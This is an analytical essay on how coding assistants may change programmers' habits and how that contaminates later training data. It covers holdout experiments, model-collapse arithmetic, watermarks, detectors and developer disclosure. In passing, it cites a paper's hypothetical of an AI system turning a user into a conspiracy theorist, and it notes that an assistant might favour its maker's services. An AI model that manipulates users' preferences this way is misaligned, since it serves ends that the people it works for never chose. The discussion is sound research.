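*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google developed to measure learned behaviour in its work on search ads. In the first, Google gives two groups different versions of the search page for months, then gives both the same version. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups saw earlier. In the second, Google gives the new version to a different random set of users each day and compares them with people who have had it for months, which shows habits while they are forming.

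Google's studies, which usually lasted about three months, showed that people gradually changed how willing they were to click on ads. As a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. A coding assistant's provider could use the same designs to compare versions of the assistant that favour different idioms, so no one would have to work without help.

Long experiments can still mislead if the groups change. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses survivorship bias, which arises when the people who remain differ from those who left. If programmers who dislike the newer idiom abandon an assistant that keeps suggesting it, the remaining users will seem to have learned to like the idiom.

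*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Microsoft held out the other half until April 2023, when it gave them access earlier than planned because many were asking for it. The consulting firm Accenture ran a similar five-month test with 320 developers. A third company invited 3,054 developers in random order over two months, which avoids the problem of teams choosing when to adopt.

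Across the three experiments, developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points. The researchers counted pull requests, saved changes and attempts to compile code, but did not compare idioms. Microsoft could still compare them if it kept the code from those months, but low uptake would limit the comparison, since only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks.

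Anthropic's randomised comparison, by Shen and Tamkin, lasted only about 75 minutes. No provider appears to have published a holdout experiment showing whether its assistant changed users' own coding habits.

### Which preference should count

Even if an experiment proved that the assistant taught a habit, the provider might not want to remove the assistant's influence from the training data. Suppose a programmer used to write database queries that were open to SQL injection, and the assistant kept suggesting placeholders instead. She found them fussy and rejected them at first, but now uses them without any suggestion.

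If her preference before exposure counts, the provider should treat her new habit as contamination and go back to suggesting the unsafe pattern. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this objective "initial reward" and warns that it can lock people into preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. A variation uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI. Under this variation, her new habit counts if she would have learned about placeholders anyway, such as from a colleague, but not if she would have learned about them only from the assistant.

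She may not have had a clear preference at the start either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats preferences as something people discover through experience. In its model, people learn most about their tastes by trying one thing at a time. Limiting their choices can keep them from discovering what they like. The paper's example is Microsoft making its own browser the default, which reduced people's exposure to Netscape's. An assistant that always suggests the same idiom may likewise keep a programmer from finding out that she prefers another.

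Judging by her preference after exposure gives the right answer here, since she now likes placeholders. But if the assistant had taught her the unsafe pattern and she had come to like how short it was, the same rule would count that as a good outcome too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes this objection to "final reward", which judges everything by the person's preferences at the end and so leaves an AI free to change them.

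The paper's main example is a man, Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this beforehand, but afterwards he wants to see conspiracy theories all the time. The paper points out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The programmer's case could have the same structure, since she first rejects placeholders and later wants them. So even knowing all of people's preferences before and after the influence may not settle which ones should count.

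The third candidate is what she would choose on informed reflection, after learning how both patterns work and what an attacker could do. This favours placeholders whichever pattern the assistant taught her, so it is the best of the three rules here. But it is hard to decide what counts as informed. The provider would have to choose what to tell her and how to present it, and the experiments with opinionated assistants show that presentation can change people's views. Reflection also helps less when two idioms are equally good, because she may choose the familiar one.

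*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proposes a stricter test, under which an AI may influence someone only if none of the person's possible selves would be worse off, by that self's own standards, than without the AI. Placeholders fail this test if the programmer's earlier self only wanted short code, but they may pass if she also wanted to keep her customers' data safe. According to the paper, in many situations the only option that passes is for the AI to do nothing.

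A provider can avoid much of this difficulty when idioms have different consequences. For example, it can test whether a pattern is secure rather than infer this from what programmers accept. When two idioms are equally good, a programmer loses nothing if the provider ignores the habit it taught her, and the choices of people who haven't used the assistant are a better guide.

For idioms between these extremes, the provider could check whether people learn good habits more readily than bad ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* reports a similar effect at Google, where people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen. The provider could repeat the earlier test, which favoured idioms at random, with pairs that independent programmers rate as unequal in quality, and measure which habits last. If the better idioms lasted longer, users would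 probably be learning from experience, but if both lasted equally well, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

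## Keeping human-origin data in retraining

Since an assistant's logs can't fully separate users' preferences from habits the assistant taught them, a developer might try to include writing that the assistant didn't influence in each new model's training data. In Hardt's mixture formula, if half the data is model-written (λ = 0.5), each round of retraining halves the gap between the model and human writing. But the formula assumes that the human half never changes. Today's public files contain accepted suggestions alongside typed lines, and many of the people typing have used assistants for years.

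### When human data follow the model

Suppose that a fraction κ of the supposedly human data mirrors the current model, perhaps because it consists of accepted suggestions that nobody marked. The share of the training set that follows the model is then

λ + (1 − λ)κ

If λ is 0.5 and κ is 0.4, the effective model-written share is 0.7. The model still approaches the human distribution because the other 30% of the data is independent, but halving the gap takes about two rounds instead of one. If λ is 0.9 and κ is still 0.4, the effective share is 0.94, and halving the gap takes 11 rounds instead of seven.

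In that illustration, people's own habits stay the same. If their habits change too, the model may never reach the original human distribution. Suppose people write the newer of two idioms 60% of the time and the first model writes it 20% of the time. In each round, people's habits move a fraction κ of the way towards the model, while the model moves 1 − λ of the way towards people. With κ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, each side covers a tenth of the gap. After one round people are at 56% and the model is at 24%, and they eventually meet at 40%. In general, the mix on which they settle gives the first model a weight of

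κ / (κ + 1 − λ)

and people's original habits the rest.

| Model-written share (λ) | Habit change per round (κ) | Weight of the first model | Final share of newer idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 40% |

A developer who compared each model with current human writing would see the gap shrink every round, which would look like success even in the last row, where human writing had shifted as far as the model had.

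Both calculations are illustrations, and no one appears to have measured κ for a real assistant. The picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives a rough figure for a few words. When people used one of the two synonyms after the game, they chose the chatbot's word about 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. That corresponds to a κ of about 0.4, but only minutes after the game. Contractor and Reyes found almost no detectable AI style in students' unaided essays a week after a single session, so lasting changes may be much smaller.

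Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. They also simulated a social network in which one source never changes its preferred word. The word spread much further when that source was a highly connected hub than when it was an ordinary speaker, and it reached people who had no contact with the hub. So even someone who has never used an assistant may pick up its habits from other people. But people can move away from a model's habits, as they did with "delve", and a constant κ can't represent that.

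There is less evidence on the full loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. This fits the idea that people and models reinforce each other, but the drops might also have occurred because a new version attracted different users or changed what people used it for. Wu and colleagues found in a simulation that greater reliance on AI could push people and models into lasting low diversity, but they assumed how people respond.

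### Archives from before assistants

Assistant suggestions can't change text that people published before assistants existed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used a pool of web pages from before 2023 that was expected to contain only a small amount of AI text. Code needs an earlier cut-off, since programmers were already using Copilot in 2021.

Even a small archive changes the outcome of the second illustration. If half of the 10% human data in the last row of the table comes from an archive in which the newer idiom's share is 60%, people's use of that idiom still falls, to about 43% after a dozen rounds. The archive then slowly raises the model's use of it, which in turn raises people's use. After 50 rounds both are within seven points of 60%, and they keep approaching it.

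Retraining on an archive of human writing and code pulls a model toward the archive's mix of choices, even when that mix has become wrong. For instance, an archive that ends in 2021 contains few calls to the function that replaced PyTorch's torch.lstsq that year. An archive is safer for choices that haven't changed for reasons other than the assistant's influence, such as the choice between two equally good variable names. A developer can also leave the archive out of training and use it to check how far current human writing has moved.

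Another option is to favour recent sources that contain less AI text. Visokay and colleagues found substantially less of it on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, even after accounting for other differences between the pages. But a model that learned current English mainly from government and university websites would probably also learn their formality.

### Marking and weighting suggestions

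When a programmer accepts a suggestion, the assistant's provider knows which characters came from the model. GitHub reports that a newer completion model for Copilot raised "accepted and retained characters" by 20%. To count these, GitHub has to follow accepted text for some time after the programmer presses Tab, so it probably has much of the information needed to mark model-written code in its logs.

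The marks disappear when the code reaches an ordinary source file. Publishing them with the file would let any developer use them, but it would also expose how each person worked, which programmers and their employers may not want. The marks would also show only where the characters came from, so they would miss cases in which a suggestion replaced the writer's own idea and the writer then typed everything by hand.

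Without logs, a developer has to infer which parts of a document came from a model. *LLMTrace* (2025) provides training data for this task, including English and Russian documents that mix human and AI passages. It leaves out texts and AI continuations of fewer than five words, so it doesn't cover the shortest completions.

If accepted text carries a mark, the provider can give it less weight in training. In the earlier made-up example, 36 of 100 programmers accepted the first of two equally good ways to open a file, and the other 64 split evenly between the two. If each accepted line has weight w, the first way's share of the training data is

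(32 + 36w) / (64 + 36w)

The first way's share is 68% if accepted suggestions count at full weight, 61% at half weight, and 50% at zero weight. Zero is the right weight if the 36 accepted only for convenience. If all 36 already preferred the first way, the true share is 68%, and zero weight would hide a real preference. The provider could use the experiments that randomly hide suggestions to decide which weight comes closest to the true share.

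Corrections may deserve extra weight because they contain something the model didn't produce. Echo's filter partly works against this by dropping many unusual edits. But training mostly on corrections would give the model a distorted picture of ordinary code. Programmers don't correct suggestions that were right, so the most obvious line would appear in training less often than people want it. The data would also overrepresent people who edit suggestions often.

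### Paying people to work unassisted

A developer can instead pay people to write without an assistant. The experiment by Contractor and Reyes shows how much supervision this can take. They seated students in a lab, had them put away their phones, and had proctors watch for AI use. AI use was close to zero in the group that wasn't allowed it. A company that hires contributors online would have much less control. People can also be reluctant to work without AI, as METR's developers were.

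Collecting human-origin data may be practical for fine-tuning, since GitHub's next-edit model did best with a smaller, carefully chosen set of recorded edits. GitHub doesn't say whether the volunteers who supplied those edits had Copilot switched off, so their sessions may not be human-origin data. Pretraining needs far more text than anyone could collect by recording volunteers.

Contributors also bring their existing habits, including any they picked up from assistants. A developer could look for people who have never used an assistant, but those people may differ from the users the model is meant to serve. Asking regular users to stop using assistants for several months before contributing would help only if their habits fade in that time.

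### Finding model text afterwards

A watermark lets a provider recognise its own model's text without keeping a log. For example, the model can slightly favour a secret half of the possible words at each step. If it picks from that half 60% of the time and a human writer does so 50% of the time, a ten-word completion contains about six favoured words instead of five, which is too small a difference to identify the source. In a text of about 400 words, the excess is large enough that chance would produce it in only about one in 30,000 human texts. If only a tenth of a document came from the model, reaching the same level of confidence would take about 40,000 words.

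Accepted suggestions are among the hardest kinds of text to watermark, especially in code, where the model often has only one correct way to continue and can't choose a word the watermark favours instead. Watermarks work better for whole articles or files, if the writer doesn't change much and the developer collecting them can check for the mark. The developer would also need every company whose models wrote part of the data to cooperate.

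Detectors don't need that cooperation. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether one could protect retraining when nobody knows which passages are human. In each round, small language models learned from a pool of Wikipedia passages and earlier models' continuations. The detector estimated the probability q that a passage came from a model, and the researchers then drew training passages at random with weights proportional to

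(1 − q)^b

where b controls how strongly the method favours text that looks human. With b = 2, a passage with a q of 20% gets 16 times the weight of one with a q of 80%. No passage could appear more than ten times.

After nine rounds, the models predicted human text better than models trained on the whole pool, with perplexity 1.5% to 7.4% lower in 11 of 12 comparisons and 26% lower in the other. When half the pool was human-written, the method also beat training on that half alone. Drayson and colleagues attribute this to choosing the right model-written passages. However, they drew 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contained, or three times as many as its human half, so extra training could explain some of the advantage. They tested only fine-tuning, on models with at most 360 million parameters, and didn't test code.

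Detectors also tend to be weakest on the newest models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test in which several models wrote their own versions of 100 scientific abstracts from 2010. Shortly after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the commercial detector Pangram classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human, although it made no mistakes on the human ones. An updated version in May did much better. If 24% of a collection came from a model whose text a detector missed 66% of the time, filtering would lower that model's share only to 17%. A detector that caught 90% of the model's text would lower it to 3%. Developers can limit the problem by rescanning recent data after each detector update.

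Filtering can also remove human text by mistake. Open Pangram misclassified human pages far more often when they combined English with another language, so a strict filter could make the remaining human data less varied. The AI text that passes the filter will be the text that looks most human, including much of the lightly edited text that may matter most in feedback loops.

Ordinary quality filters cannot replace detectors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to feed defective material to AI crawlers. The researchers searched FineWeb, a public training dataset, for 36 captured pages of nonsense from one tool and found only one of them, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. Code got through much more easily. When the researchers reproduced a coding dataset's filters, 93.6% of another tool's code passed, although about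 two thirds of the code they audited had defects.

### What tests and experts can replace

Such defects are a reason to check whether the data is correct instead of asking who wrote it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models retrained only on output that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts. For linear regression, they prove that retraining moves the model towards the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer its judgements are centred on. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

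If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model can improve at first and then get worse. Suppose programmers use the newer idiom 60% of the time, a model uses it 20% of the time, and the verifier is calibrated to 80%. If each round of retraining halves the gap between the model and the verifier, the model's use of the idiom rises from 20% to 50%, 65% and 72.5%, and approaches 80%. The difference between the model's usage and the programmers' falls from 40 points to 5 in two rounds, then rises towards 20.

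Yi and colleagues also tested verification on a model that generates handwritten digits. The model started with only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers used a verifier to select the best 10% of the model's output for each digit, then retrained the model on those images. Its error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images, while retraining without a verifier made the images much worse. But the strongest verifier had learned from 60,000 real images. Similarly, in a test with news summaries, the verifier scored each summary against a reference summary from the dataset. In both tests, much of the outside information came in through the verifier instead of the training set.

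Tests for code can supply information that doesn't come from people's current habits. Running a function shows whether it returns the contents of a file, even if every programmer learned to write it from an assistant. For properties like this, testing the code can replace requiring that a person wrote it. Tests can miss problems such as security flaws, so experts may still have to look for them.

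Style has no such outside standard, so only people's choices can show how often each of two equally correct idioms should appear. In the digit experiment, the digits that were easiest to generate would have crowded out the others, so the researchers selected images for each digit separately. A developer could likewise set a quota for each idiom, but would need human data to choose the quotas.

Expert reviewers can judge style, but an assistant may have influenced their tastes. GitHub says there is "no universal preference" for how often its next-edit model should suggest edits, and compares the disagreement to the one over tabs and spaces. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning with a model as grader. Yi and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this method, but it suggests that repeated training on one grader's judgments could move the assistant towards that grader's preferences.

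### What filtered model output can improve

Developers also have good reasons to use model-written data. It costs little to produce, and with suitable checks it can improve a model, as it did in experiments by Yi and colleagues. GitHub trained a smaller next-edit model on data from larger models and reports no loss of quality. Removing all model output from the training data could therefore make an assistant worse.

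Large models may also tolerate poor data better than expected. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that quality filtering mattered less as the computing power used for training increased, though it probably still matters when computing power is scarce. That result comes from web pages with little AI text, so it doesn't show that models would tolerate large amounts of other models' output.

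These studies measure improvement by prediction error, image quality and similar scores. A model can improve on all of them and still stop using one of two good idioms or favour its maker's own services. Filtering the next training set also doesn't undo habits users have already learned. To detect these changes, a developer has to compare the model's choices with those of people the assistant has influenced less.

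### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company makes such comparisons or how it filters its data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although both the questions and the companies covered had changed. Training data and the use of released models were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The questions cover the sources of usage data, newly commissioned human data and synthetic data, so a company could answer fully without tracing individual suggestions. IBM scored 95, which suggests that much more disclosure is possible.

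In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for its V3 base model and added no synthetic data, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports a similar admission about the base model for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. DeepSeek's description of its training methods lists filters for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement, but not for AI-written text.

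GitHub's announcement of its 2026 policy doesn't specify whether training will treat users' own code differently from Copilot's output. Since GitHub already counts the suggested characters that users accept and keep, it could report what share of its training examples those characters make up.
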